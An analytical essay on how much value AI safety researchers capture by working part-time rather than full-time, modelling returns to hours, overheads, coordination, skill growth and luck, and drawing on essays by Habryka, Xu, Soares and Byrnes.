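# Part-time and full-time research in AI safety, and the split between technical and non-technical work

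## The two questions and how value is measured

AI safety is the field that works to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, whether people misuse it or it behaves in ways its developers did not intend. The field is small, with roughly 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff worldwide in 2025, about 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work. It has more open problems than experienced people, so it matters how those people spend their time.

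The first question is how much of the value remains when a researcher who could work on AI safety full-time works on it half-time, four days a week, or only in the evenings. The second is whether a capable person who is free to choose should do technical research or go into policy, advocacy, operations or management. The two questions often come up together. For example, an organisation that can afford one more salary may have to choose between a full-time junior researcher, two experienced half-time researchers, and an operations manager who would take over paperwork from its current researchers.

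### Technical and non-technical work

Technical work means research and engineering on AI systems themselves, aimed at making them safe. It includes interpretability (trying to work out what happens inside a model) and designing tests for dangerous behaviour. Non-technical work covers policy research, advocacy, communication, operations, management, grantmaking (choosing which projects a funder should pay for) and field-building (recruiting, training and placing people in the field). A generalist is someone who runs programmes, operations or organisations instead of doing research.

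Some jobs are hard to classify as technical or non-technical. A research team's manager may need to understand every experiment without running any, and a policy analyst who drafts technical standards for a regulator needs a good deal of engineering knowledge. Anyone who counts staff has to put such people in one category or the other, which is one reason to treat the figures of 600 and 500 as approximate.

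### Hours, full-time equivalents and marginal value

A full-time equivalent, or FTE, is one person's full-time work, or several people's part-time work adding up to the same hours. For research staff, *Employed in R&D in FTE*, from the United Nations trade and development body (UNCTAD), officially defines it as the working hours spent on research and development over a period, usually a year, divided by the hours people conventionally work in that period. A lecturer who spends half the week teaching and half doing research is therefore 0.5 FTE of research, despite having a full-time job.

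There is no agreed cut-off for part-time work. IZA World of Labor's *Are part-time workers less productive and underpaid?*, a review of the economic evidence, cites the International Labour Organization's definition, "substantially less than normal" working time, and the OECD's harmonised definition, under 30 hours a week. European data on working hours show peaks at around 20 and 30 hours. According to the review, the effects on pay and productivity are likely to differ between short and long part-time work. For research, part-time means clearly less than a normal working week, whether the work is a paid job, done alongside another job, or unpaid.

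An FTE measures time, and value is what that time produces. Average value is the total divided by the number of people or hours. Marginal value is what one more person or hour would add to what is already there, and most decisions depend on it. Suppose a team has three researchers who each produce 10 units of value a year while losing one day in five to administration. A fourth researcher, who needs a lot of supervision, would add 4 units. An operations manager who took over the administration would give each researcher a quarter more research time, adding 7.5 units in total if value rises in proportion to hours. The manager is therefore the better next hire, even though the average researcher on the team produces more than the manager would add. With other numbers the researcher could be the better hire, so a high average value for technical research is not enough to decide where the next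 person should go.

The same distinction applies to the hours in one person's week. Working half the hours produces less than half the value if each hour adds more than the one before (increasing returns), and more than half the value if each hour adds less (diminishing returns).

Some tasks, such as reading new papers and attending team meetings, take the same amount of time however many hours a person works, which tends to produce increasing returns to longer hours. The economist Martin Feldstein argued in 1967, as summarised in *Long working hours*, that setting-up time and breaks do not grow in proportion to the official working day, so a longer day can bring a more than proportionate increase in effective work. Coordination has a similar effect when an organisation replaces one full-time person with two part-time ones, because people spend time keeping one another informed and dividing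 the work. Fatigue pushes towards diminishing returns, as does sensible prioritising, since a person who cuts hours can drop the least useful tasks first. *Long working hours* favours the view that returns are mildly diminishing.

### A formula for the value of part-time work

The share of value captured is the value a person produces part-time divided by what the same person would produce full-time. To put a number on it, suppose that value grows as a power of hours: V = a × h^b. Here h is weekly hours, a stands for everything else that affects the result (ability, the importance of the problem), and b sets the shape of the curve. Someone who works a share s of a full week of H hours produces a × (sH)^b, against a × H^b for full-time work. Dividing the one by the other removes both a and H:

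share of value captured = s^b

When b is 1, half the hours give half the value. Returns are increasing when b is above 1 and diminishing when it is below 1.

| Share of a full week worked | b = 0.7 | b = 1 | b = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day a week (s = 0.2) | 32% | 20% | 12% |
| Half-time (s = 0.5) | 62% | 50% | 41% |
| Four days a week (s = 0.8) | 86% | 80% | 75% |

The choice of b changes the answer by 21 percentage points at half-time and by 11 points at four days a week. Even with the pessimistic b, a researcher working four days a week produces three-quarters of the full-time value.

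On this curve, b is also the ratio of the marginal value of an hour, a × b × h^(b−1), to the average value, a × h^(b−1). The last hour of the week is therefore worth 30% more than the average hour if b is 1.3, and 30% less if b is 0.7. Two half-time researchers count as one FTE, but before any losses from coordination, they produce 81% of the value of one equally able full-time researcher if b is 1.3, and 123% if b is 0.7.

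Economists who study pay use the same curve. In *Labor Supply and Occupational Choice*, Erosa, Fuster and colleagues (2022) model the effective work a person supplies as hours raised to the power 1 + θ, which corresponds to b. They consider a θ between 0 and 0.4 reasonable for occupations with shorter average hours, and think θ is probably no more than 0.5 higher in long-hours occupations. So b would be between 1 and 1.4 in the shorter-hours occupations and probably at most 1.9 in the long-hours ones. At 1.9, half-time work would capture only 27% of the value of full-time work. They say that definitive estimates do not exist. Their exponent combines an immediate penalty for short hours with learning by doing, the skill that people build up faster when they work more. The second effect takes years to show, so a researcher's b could well be higher over a decade than over six months.

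In *Part-Time Penalties and Heterogeneous Retirement Decisions*, Ogawa (2025) fitted the curve to Japanese data. Ogawa first ranked more than 200 occupations by the gap in hourly pay between people who work 10 hours a week and people who work 40, after adjusting for age, sex, education and family circumstances. Researchers and IT engineers are in the half with the larger gaps. In a model matched to data on men from 2015 to 2019, the exponent was about 1.41 for that half and 1.25 for the other. Someone working half-time would therefore earn 38% and 42% of full-time earnings, respectively.

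These exponents may not apply directly to AI safety. They describe what employers pay, which can differ from what people produce. IZA World of Labor cites Belgian data in which women who worked part-time were as productive as full-timers but earned less. The same review reports several analyses in which the hourly pay gap disappeared or nearly disappeared when researchers controlled in detail for occupation and sector. In Ogawa's sample, only about one in 400 Japanese men aged 25 to 59 worked under 1,000 hours a year in a high-penalty occupation, and those few may be unusual in ways the data do not record. Nobody has measured b for AI safety researchers, so the values 1.3 and 0.7 are best read as plausible illustrations of the two patterns.

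The curve is also a simplification, and it fits worst at very low hours. Suppose a researcher's 40-hour week includes 8 hours of reading and meetings that stay fixed however many hours they work, and every other hour is equally useful. Working four days a week then leaves 24 of the 32 useful hours, or 75%, the same as with b at 1.3. Working half-time leaves 12 of the 32, about 38%, which is closer to b at 1.4. Working one day a week leaves none, because the reading and meetings take up the whole day.

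### Three situations that "part-time" covers

The case for part-time work is strongest when people rest in the time they gain, because their remaining hours may improve. Collewet and Sauermann (2017), in *Working hours and productivity*, followed call-centre agents whose hours a central schedule varied from day to day. They found that the same agent took longer over each call as hours rose, even though most of the jobs were part-time. This shows that fatigue can set in early, but not that it outweighs fixed costs in research, where the work is very different and a team has many more of those costs than a call centre. Working shorter days reduces fatigue but repeats the daily start-up time, while working four full days avoids one start-up but leaves each day as tiring as before.

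Others split a normal week between two jobs, say a university post and a job at a safety organisation. Their total hours do not fall, so they get no extra rest to offset the fixed overhead, and each employer has its own meetings and correspondence. A value of b above 1 is more plausible for them. The exception is when the two jobs share some of that overhead. For example, someone who teaches machine learning and also does safety research reads many of the same papers for both.

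Someone who does ten hours of unpaid research a week, in the evenings and at weekends on top of an ordinary job, works a quarter of a 40-hour research week. That gives 16% of full-time value if b is 1.3 and 38% if b is 0.7. Both figures are probably too high, because they count an hour after a day's work as equal to an hour in the morning. But full-time research is often not a realistic alternative. *Doing Research Part-Time is Great*, a first-person essay by someone with a day job, points out that money, skills and geography keep many seriously interested people out of full-time academic work. Their alternative is no research at all, so even 16% is a gain. An organisation deciding whether to fill a post with a half-time researcher may have a full-time candidate to compare them with.

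### Why papers, citations and hours are imperfect measures

The value of AI safety work lies in reducing the likelihood or severity of harm, but nobody can directly observe how much one person's work does this. Studies therefore use things they can count. Hours are the easiest to count, but using them to measure value assumes that b equals 1, which is the question under study.

Counting papers is the usual alternative, but every co-author lists the same paper, so adding co-authors raises the count per researcher without producing more papers. If N researchers produce P papers with k authors each, each researcher lists P × k / N papers on average. Ten researchers who write ten papers list an average of two each if they write in pairs and four each if they write in groups of four.

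*More Papers, Not More Output* (Leibel, 2026) tested how much this matters, using publication records from more than 200,000 early-career researchers at Western institutions in five science, engineering and health fields. The main analysis compared the first ten years of the careers of people who began publishing in the late 1990s and people who began in the early 2010s. The later group appeared on 22% to 46% more papers, depending on the field, and the number of authors per paper rose by 39% to 62%.

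Leibel then divided the credit for each paper by author position, giving the first author the largest share and the last author the second largest. On a three-author paper, the first author gets about 61%, the last 28% and the middle 11%. With credit divided this way, output rose by 8% in chemistry and materials science, fell by 9% in the life sciences, and showed no clear change in the other three fields. The rise in chemistry disappeared under other choices of database and credit rule, but the fall in the life sciences remained.

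The choice of counting rule can reverse a comparison between part-time and full-time researchers. Suppose a half-time researcher is one of six authors on each of four papers, and a full-time colleague is one of two authors on each of two papers. The half-time researcher's output is 200% of the colleague's by raw count, but 67% if credit for each paper is divided equally among its authors. Citation measures can have the same problem. The h-index, the largest number h such that a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each, gives every co-author full credit, and Leibel warns that such indicators may reward membership of large networks over individual work.

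Even the adjusted count measures only published output. Leibel notes that publication records contain no information on time or effort, so output per person can stay flat while the work behind each paper grows. The records also do not show whether a paper made any AI system safer. Paper counts are an even worse measure for the placement question, because an operations manager or a grantmaker may publish nothing in a whole career, and a comparison based on papers would value that work at zero.

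## The case for full-time research

People who favour full-time research believe that someone who halves their hours loses more than half of the value of their work. In the formula V = a × h^b, where V is value and h is hours, this means that b is above 1. They point to fixed overheads, the effort of coordinating more people, the skill that comes with practice, competition for a few top places, and research ideas that only one person can pursue. These arguments rest on simple models and personal experience, with some data from other fields on competition and luck.

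### Overheads that stay the same

The larger the fixed overhead, the more a part-time researcher loses. If reading and meetings take up 10 hours of every week, a 40-hour week leaves 30 hours for research and a 20-hour week leaves 10, so half the hours give only a third of the research time. In general, if a full week has H hours, the overhead takes F hours, and the person works a share s of the week, then:

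share of research time kept = (sH − F) / (H − F)

With these numbers, a four-day week keeps 22 of the 30 research hours, or 73%.

The forum post *Decreasing focus over time may not mean decreasing productivity* applies the same reasoning to very long weeks. If someone has 20 hours of peripheral tasks a week, going from 30 to 60 hours of work raises their core work from 10 hours to 40. Their output more than doubles if the extra 30 hours are, on average, more than a third as productive as the first 10. The author accepts that 20 hours of peripheral tasks is extreme, and expects the effect to be larger early in a career, because senior people usually spend more of the week on core tasks. A commenter added that peripheral tasks are hard to delegate. For example, an assistant who attends a meeting in a manager's place needs the authority to make decisions there, and may know too little to make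 them well.

The main reply is that much of the overhead is not fixed. A half-time researcher can skip some meetings and read only the papers that matter for the current project. If that cuts the overhead from 10 hours to 7, half-time work keeps 43% of a full-time researcher's research time, and if it cuts it to 5, half-time work keeps half.

Rest can also make up some of the loss. With the full 10 hours of overhead, a half-time researcher would have to be 50% more productive in the remaining hours to produce half as much as a full-time researcher. Someone on a four-day week would need to be only 9% more productive to produce four-fifths as much. A 9% gain from rest seems quite possible, but 50% is a lot to expect. Fixed overhead is therefore a good reason to avoid half-time work in a job with many meetings, but a much weaker reason to avoid a four-day week.

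### The cost of coordinating more people

Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit behind LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI safety. In *Increasing returns to marginal effort are common*, a memo that began as advice to Lightcone's staff, Habryka (2025) argues that one person working 40 hours a week is worth more than two people working 20 hours each. Someone working alone can easily keep track of a whole project, but two people have to divide the work and keep each other informed. The hours that let one person finish a project alone are therefore especially valuable.

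Habryka guesses that in larger groups the time spent keeping up with colleagues grows roughly with the square of the number of people, because everyone has to keep up with everyone else. If each new employee takes up half an hour of every colleague's week, the 80th takes up about 40 hours of other people's time, which is as much as the new employee works. A commenter on *Increasing returns to effort are common*, the same memo under a later title, argues that the problem is even worse, because the organisation gains the hours of its newest employee but loses hours of its average employee, which are presumably more productive.

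To illustrate the burden of coordination, Habryka counts n² minutes for a meeting in which each of n people gives a one-minute update to all the others. Sohaib Imran objected that one-to-one meetings would take n² minutes, but a joint meeting takes only n, because each person speaks once. Neel Nanda defended the original figure, arguing that staff time is what matters. Both counts are correct, since n measures the meeting's length and n² measures the staff time it uses. With 20 people, the meeting lasts 20 minutes and uses 400 minutes of staff time. With 40 people, it lasts 40 minutes and uses 1,600. Habryka's count is more relevant here because the question is how much of an organisation's staff time coordination uses.

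A larger numerical example in the memo has a real error. Habryka imagines a business with 400 employees in which an hour of effective work is worth $100. The business could pay nothing to people who worked less than 20 hours, because coordination would take up all their time. That implies 20 hours of coordination per person each week, or 3 minutes for each of the 400 employees. Someone who works h hours should therefore produce 100 × (h − 20) dollars a week, but Habryka's figures are lower:

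| Hours worked | Value in Habryka's memo | Value from the stated assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| First 30 | about $300 | $1,000 |
| Next 10 | about $700 | $1,000 |
| Next 20 | about $1,667 | $2,000 |

The memo's figures fit a different formula, 100 × (h − 20)² / h, which gives $333, $667 and $1,667. This formula multiplies the effective hours by the effective share of the week, which subtracts the coordination time twice. Habryka gives no reason for this. Under the stated assumptions, an employee working 30 hours produces half as much as one working 40, but the memo's figures imply 30%. Every hour after the 20th is also worth the same $100, so if the number of staff stays constant, the example is another case of a fixed cost.

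Returns do rise more steeply if the amount of work is fixed and the organisation can shrink. At 40 hours a week, the 400 employees have 20 effective hours each, or 8,000 in total. If everyone worked 50 hours, 200 people could do the same work, because each would spend only 10 hours on coordination and have 40 left. A 25% longer week would therefore halve the staff needed. But this result depends on the business being very badly organised. At 40 hours a week, its 400th employee adds almost nothing, and a sensible manager would have split the staff into departments long before hiring that many. Habryka calls the assumption naive and says that departments and hierarchies exist to avoid this coordination cost.

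Most AI safety teams are far smaller than 400 people. Suppose each member of a team spends half an hour a week keeping up with each colleague. Five full-time researchers have a total of 190 hours a week left for research, and ten half-time researchers have 155, which is 18% less. If keeping up with a colleague takes 3 minutes a week, as in Habryka's business, the difference is only 2%. The loss depends mostly on how closely the team members have to work together, and it hardly affects someone who works alone on a self-contained project.

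### Skill that builds up with practice

Experienced researchers produce more per hour, and people who work part-time gain experience more slowly. Mark Xu, an alignment researcher (someone who works on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), made this argument in a comment on a post by Kaufman (2022), *Increasing Demandingness in EA*. The post is about how much effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, should ask of its members. Another reader had suggested that people could give 10% of their time, as many members already give 10% of their income. Xu replied that ten people doing this would achieve less than one person working full-time, because over 40 years each of them would gain only four years of experience, while the full-time person would gain 40.

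The size of the gap depends on how fast skill grows. Suppose a beginner produces 1 unit in a full-time year, and output per year rises by 5% with each full-time year of experience. The full-time person produces 1 + 1.05 + 1.05² and so on for 40 terms, or about 121 units. Each of the others produces only the first four terms, 4.3 units, so the ten of them produce about 43. Each of them gives 10% of a full-time career and captures 3.6% of its value, which corresponds to a b of about 1.45. Other assumptions give very different results:

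| How skill grows | Ten people at 10% | One full-time person |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | 40 | 40 |
| 2% per full-time year | 41 | 60 |
| 5% per full-time year | 43 | 121 |
| 5% per full-time year, but only for the first ten | 43 | 61 |
| 5% per calendar year, because the other job teaches the same skills | 121 | 121 |

Xu's own guess implies much faster growth. In the comment, Xu considers it plausible that one year of work by someone with 20 years of experience is as useful as ten years of work by people with three years of experience. That would require productivity to grow tenfold over 17 years, or about 14.5% a year. At that rate, someone at the end of a 40-year career would be more than 200 times as productive as a beginner. Growth that fast may be realistic for a few years, but hardly for a whole career.

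Xu's two caveats were that work done now may be worth more than work done later, and that people whose main job resembles their safety work keep improving at both. The last row of the table shows that if the other job teaches exactly the same skills, the disadvantage of part-time work disappears. A machine learning engineer who does safety research one day a week probably comes much closer to this than a lawyer who does the same. The disadvantage is also smaller over a few years, since skill has little time to compound.

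In a longer essay, *Your Time Might Be More Valuable Than You Think*, Xu applies the same idea to a single hour. If w(t) is what a person produces per hour after t hours of experience, a career of T hours produces the sum of w(t) from 0 to T. An hour saved today adds an hour to the end of the career, when the person is most skilled, so it is worth w(T) rather than what the person can produce now. Xu's example is a trader who earns $100 an hour and expects to earn $1,000 an hour in ten years. Without discounting, the trader should pay up to $1,000 to save an hour now. At a 7% yearly return on investments, the figure falls to about $500.

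This reasoning can also count against very long hours. Xu calls a year lost to burnout a disaster, because the person loses the final and most productive year of their career. With 5% growth over 40 years, that year is worth 6.7 times as much as the first. Someone whose long hours lead to burnout could easily lose more than they gained.

Linch, a forum user in the same discussion, agreed with Xu's conclusion but wrote that coordination seemed to be a much bigger obstacle than learning. Linch thought it is very hard to manage volunteer researchers who work about four hours a week, presumably irregularly. This matches the overhead calculation, in which people with only a few hours have no time left for research.

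### Competition

Habryka's simplest case of increasing returns is a contest where the winner takes everything. Someone who does 98% as well as the best competitor gets nothing, so nearly all the value comes from the last bit of effort that puts a person ahead. Software markets often work roughly like this, because users can switch to a better product quickly and cheaply.

Even then, working 20% less matters only if it changes who wins. This is most likely when many people of similar ability compete for a few places, as they do for permanent university posts. An early win can also lead to later ones. A study of research funding found that people who narrowly won a grant went on to receive more than twice as much further funding as those who narrowly missed it. A researcher who still needs a post or a first grant therefore has more reason to work full-time than someone who already has a secure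 position.

The race to publish a result is much less extreme. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studied structural biology, where teams work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require researchers to deposit their results in a shared database before publication, and the database keeps them hidden for a few months. This allowed Hill and Stein to find 1,611 races in which separate teams had finished the same work without seeing each other's results. The teams that came second were only 2.6% less likely to publish. Their papers received 21% fewer citations than the winning papers, which still gave them 44% of the two papers' combined total.

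Scientists tend to think that losing is much worse than this. The 822 structural biologists Hill and Stein surveyed expected the loser to receive 59% fewer citations. They put the chance of a rival publishing first, after they had submitted their own paper, at 27%, when the data showed about 3%. Still, scientists who lost a race did receive 20% fewer citations for their later work. These figures are for teams that had finished when their rival published. Hill and Stein also looked at teams that had done their first experiments but not yet deposited a result. Those teams took 1.4 years longer to get from experiment to deposit than teams beaten at the later stage, partly because they widened their papers to include more structures and more analysis of what the protein does. Part-time researchers, whose projects take longer, are probably more likely to be overtaken at this earlier stage.

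Citations reward the author, but AI safety research is meant to reduce harm. If two teams are about to find the same way of testing a model for dangerous behaviour, the field gets the test whichever team is first, and the winner mainly makes it available a little earlier. Competition is thus a good reason for an individual to work long hours when a job depends on it, but it is much weaker evidence of how much the work helps the world.

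### Heavy tails and luck

A few researchers and a few results account for a large part of the total impact of research. If only people who work as hard as possible can join this small group, working 20% less could reduce someone's expected impact by far more than 20%. A simple model shows when this is true.

Suppose a person's impact follows a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a normal, bell-shaped distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The median impact is e^μ. The average is higher, at e^(μ + σ²/2), because rare large successes pull it up. Now suppose that extra hours raise μ by less and less, so that μ = log h, and leave σ unchanged. Then:

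expected impact = h × e^(σ²/2)

Expected impact is linear in hours, so someone who works 20% less loses exactly 20% of it. This holds however heavy the tail is, because the tail affects only the constant that multiplies hours. If instead μ = b × log h, expected impact is the same constant times h^b, the curve from the previous section. A heavy tail alone therefore does not produce increasing returns.

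Expected impact is convex in hours, meaning that returns increase, if b is above 1 or if extra hours widen the distribution enough as well as raising its median. For example, suppose σ² is 2 for a full-time researcher and 1.5 for a half-time one, with μ = log h for both. The half-time researcher's median impact is half the full-time level, but their expected impact is only 39% of it, because they have fewer very large successes. A tail heavier than the lognormal's does not change these returns unless hours affect its shape.

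If only breakthroughs matter in AI safety, as some people believe, working part-time reduces a researcher's chance of success proportionally more than it reduces their hours, even in the linear version of the model. Suppose a full-time researcher has a 1% chance of a breakthrough. If σ is 1, someone working 20% less has a 0.54% chance, and someone working half-time has a 0.13% chance. If σ is 2, the chances are 0.74% and 0.38%. Hours matter less when talent and luck vary more, which is the main reply to the argument from heavy tails.

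Luck seems to matter a great deal. *Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2019) covers 28 kinds of career in science, film, music and books. It models the impact of each work as the product of a factor that stays the same throughout a person's career and a random factor that differs for each work. On a logarithmic scale, the random factor accounted for more than half of the variation in every field, and among the sciences it ranged from 52% in theoretical computer science to 56% in space science and astronomy. But "luck" here includes everything that differs between one person's papers, such as the time spent on each, so these figures don't measure the share of success that effort cannot change.

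Janosov and colleagues also found that each work in a person's career is equally likely to be their most successful. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, found nearly the same pattern among programmers who publish software packages, though the biggest success was slightly more likely to come early. They detected no change in the balance between luck and lasting personal advantage after the release of ChatGPT.

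If each project is like a lottery ticket, a half-time researcher who completes half as many projects has half the total impact, but their best single result falls by less than half. When σ for individual projects is 1, the typical best result from 10 projects is 72% as large as the typical best from 20. When σ is 2, it is 52% as large.

The case for full-time research depends heavily on whether extra hours mainly produce more projects or better ones. If they mainly produce more, a part-time researcher's contribution shrinks roughly in proportion to their hours, or by less if only their best result counts. If they mainly improve each project, part-time researchers are much less likely to produce a breakthrough. Studies of careers cannot show which is true, because they count finished works and not the hours spent on them.

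### Research that only one person can lead

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has worked on alignment since long before the field grew, has argued that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that a team four times as large would need far more than a quarter of the time. Each researcher capable of setting a direction tends to pursue a new one and does little to speed up the others. Soares reports several failed attempts to get such people to work on the same agenda, and estimates that support staff and a few like-minded colleagues can make one of these leaders perhaps twice as fast.

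Soares illustrates the problem with a deliberately crude model in which every leader's approach would eventually succeed, but only after 30 years of study. Adding more leaders with their own approaches does not bring the first success any closer. Soares was writing about the number of people, but the model also applies to hours. If nobody else can advance a leader's idea, a leader who works half-time needs 60 years, and hiring a second half-time leader does not shorten that time.

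This conclusion assumes that every approach takes a fixed time. Suppose instead that an approach is equally likely to succeed in each year of full-time work, however long it has already taken, and that the average wait is 30 years. If n full-time leaders each follow a different approach, the first success takes 30/n years on average. Two half-time leaders would each wait 60 years on average, but the first success would come after 30, the same as with one full-time leader. A mixture of the two assumptions is probably more realistic. If an approach needs ten years of full-time preparation before it can succeed, and then takes another 20 on average, one full-time leader needs 30 years. Two half-time leaders need 40, because each spends 20 years preparing and the first success then takes another 20 on average.

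Critics also question how much of the field works in this way. Soares sets aside incremental work, but most researchers do it, and many can build on each other's results. In a discussion titled *psa almost nobody is working on alignment*, one commenter supported more research on foundations but thought it would be "a huge mistake" to conclude that incremental progress does not help. Others doubt that alignment needs decades of solitary thought, since progress in machine learning has come largely from repeated experiments. Researchers who fail to unite a team may simply lack management experience.

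Soares's argument is most convincing for the few people who lead an original research programme and whose ideas others have trouble taking over. It gives little reason for a research engineer on a well-defined project to work full-time.

### Habryka's own warnings

Habryka takes the argument for increasing returns further than most people, and suggests that people who can choose when to work hard should go to extremes. On this view, someone who works very intensely in their twenties and thirties and very little afterwards would produce more than someone who works normal hours throughout. In support, Habryka quotes the investor Paul Graham, who once estimated that a good programmer at a start-up could be 36 times as productive as a programmer at a large company. But only a factor of two in Graham's estimate comes from working longer hours. He multiplied that by three for higher output per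 hour, by two for not having a bad manager, and by three for having three times the ability that the old job required.

In the memo, Habryka also warns Lightcone's staff that an employer has many reasons to conclude that they should work harder, and advises them to beware of anyone who asks them to give up their other responsibilities for a project. The staff would also not get rich from the work, as the founders of a successful start-up might. Habryka's evidence comes mainly from running one organisation, which is a good reason to take his warning seriously.

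Habryka also thinks that choosing the right work matters more than working hard, and that people too absorbed in a job to tell whether it is the right one should work somewhat less and explore more. Habryka supports staff trying out jobs at other organisations, and considers two or three weeks a year reasonable, though not more than a fifth of their time. A researcher who spends 20 hours a week on an approach that can succeed produces more than one who spends 60 on an approach that cannot. The case for exploring is especially strong in AI safety, where people disagree about which research directions are useful at all.

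Finally, Habryka lists situations in which returns diminish. One is when a person works on a project that needs little coordination, and those hours are taken from work where coordination is the bottleneck. Another is when reaching users is expensive and better quality brings only modest gains. Returns also diminish when a project is short of one input and the person can supply only another. For example, a researcher may run experiments faster than colleagues can check and write them up. The last situation is when the reward matters less the more of it a person has, as money often does. Habryka says that even at Lightcone it will often be best to put only moderate effort into a project, and recommends using such periods to rest and explore.

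## The case for part-time research

Some people who defend part-time research think that b is below 1, because the hours a person gives up are worth less than the hours they keep. Others accept that part-time researchers get less done, but argue that they choose better problems, or that many of them would otherwise do no research. Most of the evidence is people's accounts of their own careers, and people whose plans worked out are more likely to write them.

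### Cutting the least valuable hours

Someone who has to cut eight hours from a 40-hour week will, if they choose sensibly, cut the least valuable eight, so working 20% less reduces the value of their work by less than 20%. One way to estimate the loss is to adapt a rule of thumb about money, that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. If time works the same way, an extra hour is worth half as much to someone who already works twice as long, and total value grows with the logarithm of hours.

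The rule can't apply from the first minute, because it would make that minute infinitely valuable. So suppose that the first 10 hours of research in a week are worth 1 unit each and the rule applies after that. The 20th hour is then worth half a unit and the 40th a quarter. For h hours of research, with h at least 10:

value = 10 + 10 × ln(h / 10)

A 40-hour week produces 23.9 units and a 32-hour week produces 21.6, so working 20% fewer hours reduces output by less than 10%. The table also shows output with the 10 hours of weekly overhead described in the case for full-time research.

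| Hours worked | Logarithmic value, no overhead | Logarithmic value, 10 hours of overhead | Equal value per research hour, 10 hours of overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 32 | 91% | 85% | 73% |
| 20 | 71% | 48% | 33% |

On these assumptions, good prioritising more than makes up for a heavy overhead at four days a week, and almost makes up for it at half-time. Some people also claim that nobody can concentrate deeply for more than about four hours a day. If they are right, researchers would lose even less by giving up the later hours.

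The main objection is that a researcher's queue of good work never runs out. An academic who gained some extra hours this month would spend them on important research planned for next month. Cutting hours by 20% likewise delays everything in the queue, so the full 20% of output is lost. The loss may be even larger, because finished work generates ideas for more work.

I find this objection convincing only if new ideas keep arriving that are as good as the old ones.

 

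Suppose instead that a full-time career has room for ten projects worth 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1, and the researcher does the best ones first. A researcher who works 20% less never reaches the last two, and so loses 3 of 55 units of value, or about 5%. Generalists probably gain more from prioritising than researchers do, because a week of hiring, mentoring and writing strategy documents contains more tasks they can drop.

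People also can't always choose which hours to cut. In *To be, or not to be, part-time in academia*, English, Santos and colleagues (2025) describe the careers of six researchers at British universities who have worked part-time. They warn that research is more "squeezable" than teaching or administration, which have fixed deadlines. Suppose a full-time lecturer spends 24 hours a week on teaching and administration and 16 on research. If the lecturer moves to a four-day week and all the lost hours come from research, a 20% cut in total hours halves research time to 8 hours.

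### Choosing a problem freely

A job working on something important also has to be one that an employer or funder will pay for now. Steven Byrnes (2022) argues in *Changing the world through slack & hobbies* that anyone who looks for both has to compromise on both, while a hobbyist can focus on what is important. Byrnes is a physicist who took up AI safety in the evenings and now works on it full-time. He accepts that a job brings the "heavy artillery" of time, money and colleagues, but thinks hobbyists can compensate with "better aim".

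Someone who does 10 hours of research a week instead of 40 has to work on a much more important problem to produce the same value. If output is proportional to hours raised to the power b, the problem must be four times as important when b is 1, about six times when b is 1.3, and about 2.6 times when b is 0.7.

Differences that large are plausible in AI safety. Byrnes writes in *My AGI safety research*, a review of his work in 2025, that practically everyone in the field thinks many of their colleagues are working on projects that would be useless or harmful even if they succeeded. But if so many professionals are wrong about what is useful, a hobbyist may well be wrong too, and has no manager or funder to object.

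Byrnes went into physics to improve solar cells, and his first example is his own work on them. As a doctoral student he joined two laboratories whose fashionable projects, in his view, had no chance of producing better cells. The two papers he co-wrote there had 1,400 and 500 citations by 2022. In his free time he tidied up and published some optical simulation code, which research staff at at least two solar cell companies have used. He concludes that only his hobby projects helped make solar cells better or cheaper. This is a good example of citations failing to measure usefulness, but the hobby projects presumably depended on skills he learned as a full-time physicist.

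His second example is AI safety. In 2019 he began reading and commenting on LessWrong in the time left over from a full-time job and two young children. He looked for ways to do safety research at work, such as joining colleagues on a military-funded project about uncertainty in machine learning, but gave up on that. His early ideas turned out to be bad, and he moved on to others. He taught himself neuroscience and blogged for about a year before applying for a grant. The first fund rejected him, but the application reached another funder, who a few months later offered him money for full-time research.

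Byrnes believes he did dramatically better this way than he would have by starting in an institution. Nobody can check that, and the value of his research direction is also uncertain. He studies how to make AI safe if someone builds it to learn the way the human brain does, and he expects today's language models to level off before they reach general intelligence. If they don't, much of his work may matter less.

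Part-time researchers need spare attention as well as spare time. Byrnes's day job alternated between laser sensors for self-driving cars, which he cared about a great deal, and military navigation software, which he did not. While he worked on the sensors, he thought about them at night and in the shower, and his safety research slowed down. It sped up again when he worked on navigation. This complicates the advice to find a day job that teaches the same skills as safety research, because such a job may also take up the person's spare attention.

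Some kinds of research, such as commenting on forums, fit into short periods better than others. Wei Dai (2019), in *Forum participation as a research strategy*, reports that his best ideas came from mailing lists and forum comments. Commenting felt more like play than work, showed him what he didn't know, and kept him up to date with other people's research. This would reduce a part-time researcher's fixed overhead, because they would be reading the field and contributing to it at the same time. Dai warns that other people may not find commenting so easy. It also can't replace running experiments.

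Much of what Byrnes values in part-time research is freedom, which full-time researchers can have too. One of his examples, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, became interested in AI safety on a sabbatical, which is usually paid time away from an academic's normal duties. In January 2025, Byrnes spent a week of his funded time on the genetics of human traits out of curiosity, and he says it has been useful to his main work ever since. Researchers whose funders allow this kind of exploration get most of the benefits of doing research as a hobby, with more time to do it.

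### Independence and access

A day job also makes a researcher less dependent on funders. A reader of Transformer, a news site about AI, argued that researchers who want to keep their judgement independent should have several sources of income, perhaps including paid work unrelated to their research. The reader admitted that this takes time and energy.

Part-time research can also help people stay in the field. In *I'm leaving AI alignment you better stay* (2020), a programmer in Japan describes a four-year attempt to become an alignment researcher, which included nine months of funding and ended when two funds turned down applications for more. A commenter with a software job had been doing unpaid alignment research since 2017 and could continue without a funder's support, though the commenter didn't know whether the work had achieved anything.

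*Doing Research Part-Time is Great* is by someone who works in finance and does biophysics research at a British university. The finance salary leaves the researcher free to pursue risky ideas, go against a supervisor's wishes, and drop topics that become dull. The researcher guesses that someone working 20% of full-time hours could be 30% to 90% as effective as a full-timer, which corresponds to a b between about 0.75 and 0.07 in the formula. 30% is possible, but 90% would mean that the other four days of the week together add only a ninth as much as the first.

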